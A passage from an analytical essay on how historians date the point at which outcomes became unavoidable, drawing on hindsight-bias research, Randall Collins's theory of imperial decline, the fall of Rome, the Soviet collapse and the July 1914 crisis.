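Fischhoff's average suggests a k of about 2. If the real odds doubled every month, the historian's date will be one month early. If they grew by 10 per cent a month, they reached 9 to 1 after about 23 months but will seem to have done so after about 16, so the date will be seven months early. The error is therefore largest for gradual deteriorations. People at the time also take longest to notice these, so the two mistakes together can leave a very wide gap between the date when contemporaries recognized the danger and the date when historians say it was too late.

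The bias can also create a date where there was none. If the probability of war never rose above 85 per cent before the fighting began, it never reached the historian's threshold. A bias that doubles the odds turns 85 per cent into 92, which passes the threshold, so the historian will find a day on which the war became unavoidable.

The calculation probably overstates the problem, because Fischhoff's students estimated how likely an ending was, not whether anybody could have prevented it. The date of a point of no return depends on q(t), the lowest probability of the outcome that any available action could achieve, which may be close to zero even when the outcome is very likely. For example, a war may be almost certain because nobody intends to make the telephone call that would stop it. Overestimating how likely the war was will distort the date only if the historian also infers that nobody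 could have stopped it.

More direct evidence about dates comes from simpler tasks. Blank, Musch and Pohl describe experiments in which a blurred picture gradually became clear. Once people knew what the picture showed, they thought they had been able to recognize it much earlier than they really had. Other psychologists found a similar error about when the solution to an anagram became obvious. Both errors concern the date of recognition rather than a point of no return, but they are in the direction the calculation predicts. There is less evidence from real history, though experts on the Cuban missile crisis gave different dates depending on how psychologists asked the question.

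### Studying only what collapsed

Researchers who study only systems that collapsed can misdate a collapse even if they remember events perfectly and have no interest in blame. Ecologists face this problem when they look for early warning signals, such as growing fluctuations, that a lake is about to fill with algae or a coral reef is about to die. Experiments on whole ecosystems are slow and difficult, so researchers often test the signals on records of past collapses. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that collapsed purely by chance. When they examined only those systems, common warning signals gave false positives at an elevated rate.

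In a set of 1,000 imaginary, identical lakes, water quality wanders up and down at random. In one year, ten of them happen to have a long run of bad months and fill with algae. The records of all ten show a decline before the collapse, because a lake without such a run would not have collapsed. Someone who has only those ten records will see a steady decline toward collapse and may place the point of no return near its start. But some of the other 990 lakes began the same decline and recovered.

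The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. It is easy to make a similar mistake about the lakes. Suppose a warning signal appears in nine of the ten lakes that collapse and in 99 of the 990 that don't. The signal precedes 90 per cent of collapses, but a lake with the signal has only about an 8 per cent chance of collapsing. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), by the same two ecologists, finds that summary statistics may be unreliable warnings even when the system behaves exactly as the theory assumes. Making a signal more sensitive reduces missed collapses but increases false alarms.

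Historians of fallen states have the same difficulty. Even if nine out of ten such states failed to pay their soldiers shortly before falling, that would not show that a state with unpaid soldiers was already certain to fall. Historians would also need to know how many states failed to pay their soldiers and survived for generations, and books about collapse rarely include those states.

### How much an outcome should change one's mind

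An obvious objection is that an outcome is evidence. Somebody who learns that the British beat the Gurkhas has learned something about the two armies, so it would be odd for them not to revise their estimate of how likely a British victory had been. Fischhoff accepted that some revision could be justified, and Fischhoff and Beyth illustrated the point with an urn that contains red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball five times, putting it back each time. The first four draws produce two red balls and two blue ones, and the fifth produces a blue one. One would have put the probability of blue at 50 per cent before the fifth draw, but should think afterwards that it had been higher.

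How much higher depends on what one assumed at the start. If every proportion of red and blue was equally likely, then after n draws, b of them blue, the probability of blue is

(b + 1)/(n + 2).

This gives 3/6, or 50 per cent, before the fifth draw and 4/7, or 57 per cent, after it. With 50 blue balls in 100 earlier draws, one more blue ball would raise the probability only from 50 to 50.5 per cent. With no earlier draws, the first blue ball would raise it from 50 to 67 per cent, which doubles the odds.

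So the doubling that Fischhoff found is not necessarily a mistake. With four possible endings, somebody who starts with no information should move from 25 per cent to 40 under the equivalent rule, which again doubles the odds. The factor should also be larger when the outcome had seemed less likely, and Fischhoff's students made larger revisions in just those cases. They had read 150 words about an obscure war, so they had almost no information. An expert on the British army in India would have had less reason to change an estimate so much.

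The students' clearer mistake, in the second and third experiments, was about what they or others would have thought without knowing the ending. Fischhoff could check their answers against those of students who really had not known it. He and Beyth could likewise check memories of the Nixon trips against the original questionnaires. But nobody has a record of the true probability of a British victory in 1814. For the war, unlike the urn, there is no well-defined model of the process that produced the outcome, and Fischhoff and Beyth acknowledged that without such a model one cannot separate unjustified revision of a probability from learning.

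Some psychologists regard hindsight bias as a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, which reports a replication with 300 people, describes earlier work by Groß and colleagues in which people misremembered their old estimates after learning facts about other things of the same kind, but made better estimates for new items. By learning more about when a war became unavoidable, a historian may similarly become worse at judging how the situation looked to the people trying to avoid it.

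The same reasoning applies to points of no return, but there the question is whether the outcome was already unavoidable on a given day. Suppose that a historian who doesn't yet know what became of a firm thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it was past saving by March. If it was, bankruptcy was certain. If it was not, let f be the probability that it went bankrupt anyway. On learning of the bankruptcy, the historian should revise the 20 per cent to

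0.2/(0.2 + 0.8f).

If capable people were trying to rescue the firm and had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if it could be saved, f is 0.1 and the probability that it was past saving rises from 20 to 71 per cent. If their chance was only 50 per cent, f is 0.5 and the probability rises to 33 per cent. If nobody was trying and the firm was sure to fail without help, f is 1 and the probability stays at 20 per cent. In that case the bankruptcy is no evidence that the firm was past saving, just as a film of the falling ball is no evidence of whether a net could have caught it if nobody fetched one.

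## The view that collapses are settled early

A historian who dates a point of no return decades before the crisis isn't necessarily showing hindsight bias. Some outcomes may depend so little on any particular decision that they were almost certain long before anybody had reason to worry. People would then recognize the point late because nothing memorable happened when they passed it. The American sociologist Randall Collins has argued that empires decline this way, and in 1980 he used his theory to forecast the end of the Soviet empire.

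### Leaves and storms

In AD 9 German tribes destroyed three Roman legions in the Teutoburg Forest. Collins (2004), in *The Uses of Counter-Factual History*, recalls a historian claiming on television that if the Romans had won, they would have spread civilization east of the Rhine, and there would have been no Germany, no Bismarck and no Hitler. This is a close-call counterfactual, a claim that a small change in the past would have produced a very different outcome. Collins replies with a second-order counterfactual, a claim that history would have returned to its actual course despite such a change. Even if the Romans had won there, Collins argues, they would have lost somewhere else, perhaps a few decades later. An empire that sends its armies ever further from home pays more to supply them and eventually meets opponents who are stronger on their own ground.

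He compares this to leaves in autumn. Leaves that survive one storm will come down after several, so their fall depends on the amount of stormy weather, not the details of any one storm. Suppose each storm has a 20 per cent chance of bringing down a particular leaf, and twenty storms will pass before winter. The leaf's chance of surviving them all is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent. Cancelling one storm raises it to about 1.4 per cent, which may change when the leaf falls but hardly affects whether it does. Historians reason the same way when they say that some other crisis would have started a European war if that of July 1914 had not.

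Collins applies the argument to people as well as battles. He thinks another authoritarian leader would probably have emerged if Hitler had died in the trenches, because Germany after 1918 had many right-wing paramilitary groups, which were merging and discarding leaders as they grew. After Martin Luther King's assassination, others competed to replace him.

If Collins is right, an empire passes its point of no return long before the visible crisis, and that point has no exact date. Collapse would already be almost certain before the first shock, and no single shock would decide the outcome.

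Collins allows single events some influence. From a survey of changes in the world's political boundaries, he estimated that shifts in the wealth and population of states take some 30 to 50 years to change the states themselves. His theory can't predict what will happen within that period, and he suggests that a single event could divert the larger pattern for about that long at most. A Roman victory in the Teutoburg Forest might have given the empire another 30 to 50 years. A Nazi victory in the Battle of Britain would have shaped history from roughly 1940 to 1980, after which the Nazi empire would have overstretched itself like any other.

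This concession is larger than it looks, because thirty to fifty years is most of an adult life, and people living under a threatened government usually want to know whether it will survive that long. An empire's fall within the next ten years and its eventual fall are different outcomes, with different points of no return. Every state presumably falls eventually, so the eventual fall may never have been avoidable.

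The argument also covers only some of the options. It shows why cancelling a storm would not save the leaf, but somebody could tie the leaf to its twig. An empire can likewise change the conditions that endanger it, for example by giving up distant provinces. Collins discusses a similar case. In the early fifteenth century, the Ming emperor recalled a Chinese fleet that had reached East Africa under the admiral Cheng Ho. Some writers call this the fateful mistake that cost China the world. Collins answers that the fleet cost more than the state could afford and had powerful enemies at court, so a later ruler would have faced the same limits. That may well be true, but the Ming dynasty ruled until 1644, so overstretch can evidently end in a retreat instead of a collapse.

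Collins adds that the emperor's thoughts were caused by his earlier conversations and the ideas around him, and that the closer sociologists look at a decision, the more inevitable it appears. Even if Collins is right, this shows only that the emperor would not have decided otherwise, not that a different decision would have failed.

Collins cites a classification of 500 books about turning points in history, in which 32 per cent concerned wars or battles and 25 per cent elections or other political decisions, while economic change did not appear as a category. He suspects that writers choose battles because it is easy to imagine a battle going the other way. But he accepts that some great changes may have depended on a rare combination of conditions that might never have recurred. The sociologist Jack Goldstone has argued this about the Industrial Revolution, which he thinks would not have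 happened if the wind in the English Channel had kept William of Orange from landing in 1688. Collins doubts it, but he claims to know enough only about wars and states, and thinks nobody yet has a good enough theory of economic or cultural change to decide.

### The forecast of 1980

Collins published his theory of state power in 1978. Brzechczyn summarizes its main principles in *O dwóch prognozach upadku realnego socjalizmu* ("On two forecasts of the fall of real socialism"). Large, rich states tend to expand at the expense of small, poor ones. States on the edge of a region, with few neighbours to fear, have an advantage over those in the middle, which tend to break up when they face enemies on several sides. An empire disintegrates once the cost of military control exceeds its resources.

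Russia had expanded for centuries from a protected position at the edge of Europe. By the 1950s it had lost this advantage because it faced the United States and its allies on one side and China on the other. It had also fallen behind in resources. According to the figures Collins used for the 1970s, the Soviet Union and its allies had 478 million people, compared with 493 million in the NATO countries and 960 million in China. The Soviet bloc produced goods and services worth $1,027 billion a year, against NATO's $3,815 billion, and had 5.5 million soldiers to its opponents' 9.3 million.

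In 1980 he lectured on the coming Soviet decline at Yale and elsewhere, to a cool reception. Brzechczyn reports that liberals thought he sounded like a general, and that Russian dissidents didn't want to hear that their enemy was weak. He didn't publish the lecture until 1986. In the published version, he correctly anticipated that the breakdown would start at the top rather than with a popular revolution, and that the country would split along the borders of its republics, which already had nominal governments of their own.

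The timing of Collins's prediction is harder to assess. In 2004 he wrote that he had forecast a collapse within 30 to 50 years (by 2010 or 2030) and had been "correct but temporally imprecise". But in his 1986 chapter, *The future decline of the Russian Empire*, he wrote that geopolitical patterns typically need between fifty years and several centuries to take effect. In a passage that Brzechczyn quotes, he expected the fragmentation to continue through the twenty-first and twenty-second centuries. The two accounts are compatible if he meant that the collapse would begin within decades but take far longer to finish. Still, few readers in 1986 would have concluded that the Soviet Union had five years left. In a mailing-list exchange among sociologists, *Re: collapse*, one contributor doubted how far Collins's writings before 1990 amounted to a prediction. Sanderson (1995), in *re: collapse*,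 replied that Collins had predicted the collapse, but perhaps by luck.

Even on the most generous reading, nobody could have used the forecast to decide when it was too late to act. Suppose Collins gave a collapse by 2030 a 95 per cent chance, and the risk was the same every year. The annual risk would then have been about 6 per cent, and the chance of a collapse by the end of 1991 about 48 per cent. A collapse in 1991 was therefore unremarkable, but so would one in 1985 or 2010 have been. A Soviet leader who took office in 1985 and read the forecast would have learned that the country was in danger, but not whether a smaller army, a withdrawal from Eastern Europe or a different economic policy could still save it, because the calculation includes no such measures.

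The forecast's success is some evidence for the theory. Suppose that in 1980 someone gave the theory a 10 per cent chance of being right, and thought a collapse by 2030 was 95 per cent likely if the theory was right and 20 per cent likely if it was wrong. After the collapse, that person should raise the theory's chance of being right to about 35 per cent. This is a large revision for a single event, but the theory is still more likely wrong than right.

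The Soviet collapse should also raise confidence in any other theory that implied it. Brzechczyn describes a rival forecast by the Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak, who worked out his theory at about the same time as Collins. Nowak developed the forecast in 1982, while the Polish government was holding him in an internment camp. He thought socialist governments would extend their control over citizens until the citizens revolted, make concessions, then tighten control again and face a wider revolt, until the whole system gave way. Nowak thus saw popular pressure as the main cause of collapse, whereas Collins thought that Soviet repression worked and that popular movements would grow strong only after the state had weakened. Both men forecast the collapse, so the collapse alone cannot show whose explanation was better. If Nowak was right, the measures that might have saved the Soviet Union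 were also different from those Collins's theory would suggest.

A better test would be to apply the theory to many states, including overextended ones that survived. The United States, which survived, may be an example, since Collins himself says that both superpowers overextended themselves in the 1970s and 1980s, though not equally.

### When the Soviet Union became impossible to save

The dates scholars emphasize for the Soviet collapse span about forty years. Collins's theory points to the 1940s and 1950s, when the country lost its protected position. Peter Turchin, who studies the rise and fall of states mathematically, writes that "in retrospect" disintegration had already set in by 1980, although the country looked like a monolith. Others emphasize the choice of Mikhail Gorbachev as leader in March 1985, the end of communist rule in 1989 and 1990, or the failed coup of August 1991.

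Much of this disagreement is about what collapsed. In 2004 the historian Stephen F. Cohen argued that the Soviet system had been reformable, and five scholars replied. In Cohen, Brown and colleagues (2004), *Discussion of Stephen F. Cohen's "Was the Soviet System Reformable?"*, the political scientist Archie Brown distinguishes the communist system from the Soviet state. He thinks Gorbachev's government had abandoned the system by 1989–90, while the state lasted until December 1991. Mark Kramer makes the same distinction and adds that the state need not have ended with the system. A historian who dates the end of communism to 1989 therefore doesn't contradict one who dates the end of the Union to 1991.

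Cohen's definition of survival is unusually broad. In an abridged version of his article in the Gorbachev Foundation's *Breakthrough to Freedom*, he counts a reformed country as still Soviet if it kept some form of socialist idea, the network of soviets (elected councils), a mixed economy with extensive welfare, and a union of Russia with at least several other republics. Such a country could have held free elections, allowed private property, and lost the Baltic states. Karen Dawisha, another of the scholars who replied to him, regards violence as the most fundamental feature of the Soviet system. By her definition, much of what Cohen calls reform would have ended the system.

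Scholars also consider different alternatives to the Soviet collapse. Vladislav Zubok, in *Collapse*, denies that the break-up was inevitable and blames Gorbachev's misguided reforms, which deprived the government of resources and strengthened separatists. He implies that the alternative was a government that reformed differently or not at all. bne IntelliNews reports that he sees Gorbachev's appointment as the critical turning point, but if later policies destroyed the Union, the appointment was not a point of no return, because other policies could still have saved it. Stephen Kotkin's *Armageddon Averted* (2001) similarly describes a decaying industrial economy but a state that could have lasted for some years if its leaders had not tried to renew it.

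Vadim Medvedev, a former member of Gorbachev's Politburo, says in his essay in the Gorbachev Foundation's volume that nobody could have preserved the Union in its old form while democratizing the country. He thinks the only chance was a real federation, and he puts that chance at perhaps "one out of ten", partly because almost every other multinational empire of the twentieth century had broken up.

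| | Outcome to avoid | Options considered | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | The empire declines in the long run | Different battles, leaders or decisions | Settled decades before; timing open |
| Kotkin | The system and the Union collapse | Carrying on without radical reform | Avoidable for some years after 1985 |
| Zubok | The Soviet order breaks up | Other economic and political reforms, or none | Not inevitable in 1985 |
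| Brown | Communist rule ends; separately, the state ends | A different leader in 1985 | Open in 1985; communist rule abandoned by 1989–90 |
| Cohen | No reformed union of Russia and several republics survives | Continued democratic reform | Not doomed when reform began |
| Medvedev | The Union dissolves | A democratic federation | About one chance in ten |

Suppose all six were asked whether, in March 1985, the Soviet leadership could have done anything to keep Russia and several other republics in one state until at least the end of the century. Cohen, Zubok, Kotkin and Brown would probably say yes. Collins would have little reason to say no, since he thinks single events can divert the pattern for decades. Medvedev's one chance in ten also implies a yes, unless an outcome counts as unavoidable once its probability reaches 90 per cent. Even then, his figure assumes democratization, and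 adding other options could only improve the odds.

More disagreement remains about 1990 and 1991. By then several republics wanted to leave, and Boris Yeltsin's Russian government was competing with Gorbachev's for power. In August 1991, opponents of a new treaty of union attempted a coup the day before several republics were due to sign it. Medvedev thinks that the coup's failure allowed Yeltsin to strip the central government of real power, and that Ukraine's later vote for independence was the most severe blow to what was left. Someone who regards the treaty as workable will place the point of no return in or after August. Someone who thinks the republics would have left anyway will place it earlier, and someone who counts military repression as an option may place it later than either. These disagreements are about what the republics and the army would have done, so using the same definitions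 doesn't resolve them.

Gorbachev's failure also doesn't prove that the Soviet system was beyond saving, though most scholars have taken the failure of his six-year effort as proof, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Soviet Might-Have-Been*. As with the failing firm, a failed rescue is strong evidence only if it had a good chance of working. If Zubok is right that the reforms were misguided, they would have failed in a healthy country too, so their failure is weak evidence about whether the Soviet Union was past saving.

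Zubok's research also casts some doubt on the mechanism in Collins's forecast. The Hub's *Review of Collapse* reports that he denies that American policies such as Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme forced the Soviet Union to retreat. According to a review for LSE (2022), however, the same book is evidence that the collapse resulted from a long decline, mainly an economic one. Both readings can be right, because a long decline can make a state much easier to destroy without making its destruction unavoidable. But Zubok offers limited help with dating the point of no return. Engelsberg Ideas' *A ship without a captain* quotes him as saying that he did not write his book as an exercise in how the Soviet empire could have been preserved.

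### When the western Roman Empire became impossible to save

Edward Gibbon gave a similar explanation of Rome's decline to Collins's in the eighteenth century. He called the decline a natural and inevitable effect of the empire's excessive size, but added that the surprising thing was how long the empire had lasted. Its long survival is a problem for the view that overextension settled the outcome early. The Teutoburg defeat in AD 9 came 467 years before the general Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy in 476. This is nine to fifteen times the period over which Collins expects shifts in resources to take effect. If Rome had already reached its limits by the time of Teutoburg, its rulers still had a long time to respond.

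Historians of the later empire look for the point of no return much closer to the end. One candidate is the crisis of 376 to 378. Large numbers of Goths fleeing the Huns crossed the Danube into the eastern half of the empire in 376 and soon rebelled. Two years later they destroyed an eastern army at Adrianople and killed the emperor Valens. Alessandro Barbero's *The Day of the Barbarians* (2007) is subtitled *The Battle That Led to the Fall of the Roman Empire*, but a battle can lead to a collapse without making it unavoidable. The eastern half lost the battle and survived for another thousand years, and the western half still had its own army and most of its provinces. The crisis is a stronger candidate for the point after which the Romans would have to live with independent armed peoples inside their borders, since they never destroyed or fully absorbed the Goths.

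A second case begins in 439, when the Vandals captured Carthage and with it the richest provinces the western government still had. Chris Wickham, a historian who emphasizes taxation, says this broke the link that had carried African taxes and grain to Rome. A government that loses its revenue can't pay the soldiers it needs to win that revenue back. If the actor is the western government and the option set is what it could do with its own resources, 439 is a plausible date for the point of no return. It isn't certain, because in 460 the western emperor Majorian was still able to assemble a fleet in Spain to retake Africa, though he lost it before it could sail.

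The eastern government had more money. In 441 it sent a force as far as Sicily to help recover Carthage, but recalled it when the Huns attacked the Balkans. In 468 it tried again with an enormous fleet, which the Vandals destroyed with fire ships near Carthage. Peter Heather, in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005), treats this expedition as the west's last real chance. He thinks victory could have restored enough revenue to support a smaller but viable western empire. After the defeat, the east could not afford another attempt in time, and the western government lasted only eight more years.

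The 29-year gap between 439 and 468 therefore comes largely from which governments are counted. People who consider only what the western government could do alone will prefer a date nearer 439, while those who include the richer eastern government will prefer 468. If the outcome is the end of imperial government in Italy by 480, and we count both governments and everything they knew how to do, then 376–378 is much too early and 439 is probably too early.

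Historians still disagree about whether a victory in 468 would have been enough. By then the Goths and other groups controlled much of Gaul and Spain, and in Italy the general Ricimer had already removed several emperors. African taxes would have paid for soldiers, but those soldiers might have obeyed Ricimer or his successor rather than the emperor. Someone who shares Collins's outlook could accept that victory would have kept an emperor in Italy past 480 and still think the western empire would have fallen within another 30 to 50 years. Later events show only that the military task was feasible for the eastern government. Its general Belisarius took Carthage in 533 with a much smaller force than the one sent in 468, but he faced a weaker Vandal kingdom, and by then Italy had been without a western emperor for more than half a century.

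## The view that wars stay avoidable until late

Collins's leaf is almost sure to fall because it has to survive twenty storms. If the season had only three storms, each with the same 20 per cent chance of bringing it down, the leaf would survive about half the time, and removing one storm would raise its chance of survival to 64 per cent. Some scholars think Europe was in that position in 1914. On their account, a general war was likely for only a few years, a rare coincidence brought it about, and governments could still have prevented it in the last days of July. If so, historians who say the war was unavoidable years earlier have put the point of no return much too early.

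The view that wars stay avoidable until late is fairly recent. In *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* (2009), the American political scientist Richard Ned Lebow recalls that historians used to describe the Europe of 1914 as dry kindling that any match would have lit. He blames this partly on hindsight bias and partly on how scholars make their reputations. Each proposes another cause of the war, and an event with dozens of plausible causes looks as if it had to happen. Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a discussion among historians, opens with the observation that some now call the First World War an improbable war.

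Germany's main ally in 1914 was Austria-Hungary, a multinational empire whose leaders saw their small southern neighbour, Serbia, as a threat. Russia supported Serbia and was allied with France. Britain had drawn close to France and Russia but had not promised to fight for them.

### Three developments at once

Lebow sets out his argument most fully in a chapter of Goertz and Levy's *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (2005). He compares the war to a house fire. The owners leave a candle on a window sill, a draught from the warped window blows a curtain into the flame, the smoke alarm has a flat battery, and nobody is at home. The house would have survived if any one of these things had been different.

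According to Lebow, the war similarly needed three largely independent developments. Germany had enemies on two sides, and its Schlieffen Plan was to defeat France before Russia could assemble its army. But Russia was building railways and enlarging its army, and by 1916 or 1917 the plan would no longer work. The Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913 had doubled Serbia's territory and population, which made Austrian leaders more willing to attack it. Russia had backed down in 1909, after Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, and its leaders were determined not to back down again. Lebow thinks that if the changes in Vienna and Berlin had come even two years apart, either Austria-Hungary would have been less intent on destroying Serbia or Germany would have been less willing to encourage it.

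Lebow estimates that without a war in 1914, Europe had at least an even chance of a peaceful decade. Suppose all the danger lay in the three years before the Schlieffen Plan became useless, with one serious crisis a year. An even chance of peace then means that each crisis had about a 21 per cent chance of starting a general war, since 0.79³ is roughly 0.5. So Lebow's estimate could hold even if each crisis was dangerous, as long as few of them were left. Europe got through crises in 1905, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13 without a general war, but these came before the changes that Lebow considers essential, so they are weak evidence about the years after 1914.

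### What the assassination changed

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. An accomplice had thrown a bomb at the archduke that morning and missed. Later the motorcade took a wrong turn, and the archduke's driver stopped to back up just where Princip was standing.

These accidents would hardly matter if another incident would have served just as well. In 1965, an attack on American barracks at Pleiku gave the United States a pretext for bombing North Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President Lyndon Johnson, compared such attacks to streetcars, because there would always be another one. Lebow denies that this was true of the assassination. It outraged both the Austrian and the German emperor, and it persuaded Austrian leaders that doing nothing would invite further attacks. It also allowed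 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, to present Russia as the aggressor. He thought he couldn't fight without the support of the Social Democrats, who feared and disliked the Russian government but would not have backed a war of aggression.

Above all, the assassination removed Franz Ferdinand, who believed that an attack on Serbia would bring in Russia and that a war with Russia might destroy the monarchy. Lebow cites the historian Samuel Williamson's suggestion that Vienna would have responded differently if Princip had instead killed Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia. Potiorek favoured war, so his death would have weakened the war party, and Franz Ferdinand, its most powerful opponent, would still have been alive. Levy and Mulligan (2021) similarly argue that the assassination was more than a pretext. Slowly changing conditions can't explain why the crisis of 1914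 led to a great-power war when earlier crises in similar conditions did not.

### From the war council to the ultimatum

The main events in the dispute over dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 December 1912 | Kaiser Wilhelm II discusses a European war with his military leaders |
| 28 June 1914 | Princip kills Franz Ferdinand |
| 5–6 July | Germany promises to support Austria-Hungary |
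| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum |
| 24–25 July | Russia approves secret military preparations; Serbia accepts most of the Austrian demands |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Britain warns Germany that it may intervene; Russia orders partial mobilization |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilization |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia |
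| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

Some of these events may be decisive only in the sense that the war would not have happened without them. That doesn't make them points of no return, since it may still have been possible to prevent the war afterward, just as anybody could blow out a candle before it sets a house on fire.

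At the meeting in December 1912, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wanted war as soon as possible. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz asked for eighteen months' delay so that the navy could finish widening the Kiel Canal. John Röhl, who published documents on the meeting, and Fritz Fischer, whose books of the 1960s put the main responsibility for the war on Germany, interpreted it as a decision to postpone the war until the summer of 1914. If they are right, Germany's leaders were no longer willing to let a major crisis end peacefully once the country was ready for war. But the chancellor was not at the meeting, and one of the admirals present wrote in his diary that it had achieved almost nothing. In February 1913 Moltke himself advised the Austrians against attacking Serbia. He may only have been waiting for a better moment, but even if the meeting did settle on war in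 1914, Germany's leaders still had eighteen months to change their minds.

The assassination removed an opponent of war in Austria-Hungary, but it didn't commit the government to anything. Austrian leaders would not attack Serbia without German support, and István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, opposed war until 14 July.

Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support on 5 and 6 July, in what historians call the blank cheque. Jack Levy, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of Goertz and Levy, considers this promise a necessary condition for a war of any kind in 1914. Fischer emphasized that German leaders also urged Vienna to hurry. Germany's promise ended the hope that Austria-Hungary would hold back because it was alone. But Germany could still withdraw its support, and on 30 July Bethmann hinted that it might. Levy argues that Bethmann had offered support only because he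 expected Britain to stay neutral, at least at the start of a war, so an early British warning would have given him a reason to withdraw it.

Austria-Hungary then took more than two weeks to act. Many of its soldiers were at home for the harvest, and its ministers didn't want to present their demands while the French president was visiting the Russian government in St Petersburg. The historian Gerhard Ritter thought swift action would have been less dangerous to peace than the delay, and A. J. P. Taylor called swift action Austria-Hungary's one chance of success. In early July much of Europe was shocked by the murders and might have tolerated a limited attack on Serbia, but that option had probably gone by the time Austria-Hungary issued its ultimatum on 23 July.

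Other options remained. After reading Serbia's conciliatory reply, the kaiser decided there was no longer any cause for war. He proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital just across the border, and halt there while the other powers negotiated. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July anyway, but its army could not begin a full invasion until 12 August, so diplomats still had about two weeks before major fighting in Serbia.

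Luigi Albertini, whose history of the war's origins is a classic, put the last chance for a British warning on the afternoon of 27 July. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, did not give one until the 29th. But Albertini also thought Bethmann might have saved the peace on the 30th by insisting that Austria-Hungary accept the plan to halt in Belgrade. The two dates are consistent, because Britain could lose its chance to prevent the war before Germany lost its own.

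### Whether mobilization meant war

On 30 July Russia ordered general mobilization, the assembly of its whole army. Albertini wrote that the time for negotiation had gone for good once Berlin heard the news.

Mobilization meant different things in different countries. For Germany it practically meant war, because the Schlieffen Plan required troops to enter Belgium and capture the forts and railway lines at Liège as part of mobilizing. The Russian army could assemble and wait behind its own border. On 31 July the tsar promised the kaiser that his troops would take no provocative action while talks continued. Germany had less freedom to wait, since its plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready.

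Fischer thought the Russian order mattered little, because Germany would have gone to war without it and was glad of the pretext. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) debates this claim. The historian Marc Trachtenberg objects that Fischer overlooked Russia's earlier preparations, which German intelligence had noticed and which frightened the German generals. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), puts more weight on 24 and 25 July, when Russian ministers approved those preparations. He thinks they made a general war much more likely, though he doesn't say they made it certain. The general in charge of Russian mobilization, Sergei Dobrorolsky, later wrote that after 24 July the war was "already a decided thing". Trachtenberg thinks this may be too extreme, and the tsar's behaviour supports him, since on 29 July the tsar ordered general mobilization and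 cancelled it the same day.

Levy thinks Russia could have delayed even partial mobilization for several days without hurting itself militarily. Austria-Hungary could not yet invade Serbia, and the more troops it sent there, the weaker it would be against Russia. But the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, and his generals did not see the advantage of waiting. Waiting therefore counts as one of Russia's options only if one includes moves that leaders could have made but had not recognized as safe.

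Trachtenberg largely accepts that Russia's general mobilization cut short talks that might have led to a settlement. On 31 July Grey was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would not support them if they rejected a reasonable German proposal. But Trachtenberg points out that governments took negotiation seriously only because war had become so likely. If Russia had moved more slowly, governments would have had more time to reach a settlement but less reason to make concessions. Levy doubts that Grey would have warned Germany without Russia's partial mobilization. Anyone imagining July 1914 without a mobilization order therefore has to consider what else would have changed.

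The German declarations of war are the latest candidates for the point of no return. Stephen Schuker, a historian who replied to Trachtenberg in the same debate, places the crucial choice in Berlin. He thinks only the leaders there looked for an excuse to strike first. Even on 1 August, though, the kaiser was prepared to fight only in the east. When a report arrived from London that Britain would stay neutral and keep France out of the fighting if Germany did not attack France, he overruled Moltke and decided to send the whole army east. The report turned out to be mistaken. On 6 August the French president, Raymond Poincaré, noted that the worst thing that could happen to France would be for Germany to accept an American offer of mediation, so he evidently thought peace was still possible.

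### Which war, and who could have stopped it

Some of these dates don't conflict, because they refer to different outcomes. Lebow calls the annexation of Bosnia in 1908 the point of no return in relations between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, but he thinks a European war remained avoidable for almost six more years. A war between those two countries was hard to prevent after 28 July 1914, but a war across the continent was not yet certain on that date. Britain's entry remained uncertain the longest. On 27 July five British ministers threatened to resign if the government decided to defend France, and Levy thinks it took the German invasion of Belgium to win over the doubters in the cabinet. Without it, Britain would have been less likely to fight, or would have joined later.

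Bethmann built his policy on keeping Britain out of the war. But he learned only on 31 July, late in the crisis, that the invasion of Belgium had to begin on the third day of mobilization. That timetable was incompatible with his best means of keeping Britain neutral.

More careful definitions would not settle what the German leaders wanted. Levy distinguishes four possible outcomes: a negotiated peace with large Serbian concessions, a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, a continental war that also involved Germany, Russia and France, and a world war that Britain joined. He then compares the order in which different scholars think Germany preferred them:

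| Interpretation | Best for Germany | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War by mistake | Negotiated peace | Local war | Continental war | World war |
| Levy | Local war | Continental war | Negotiated peace | World war |
| Fischer's school | Continental war | Local war | Negotiated peace | World war |

(Some of those who think the war was a mistake put a local war first and a negotiated peace second.)

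What Russia could have done depends on which of the last two rows is right. If Levy is right, Russia could have avoided a continental war by letting Austria-Hungary defeat Serbia. If Fischer's school is right, Germany would probably have found another reason to attack, whatever Russia did. War would then be a case of "would not" for the German leaders, who could still have chosen peace, though it may have been a case of "could not" for the Russians. The effect of a British warning doesn't depend on which row is right, because a world war comes last in all of them. Even the Germany of Fischer's school should have accepted a negotiated peace if it had been certain in time that Britain would fight.

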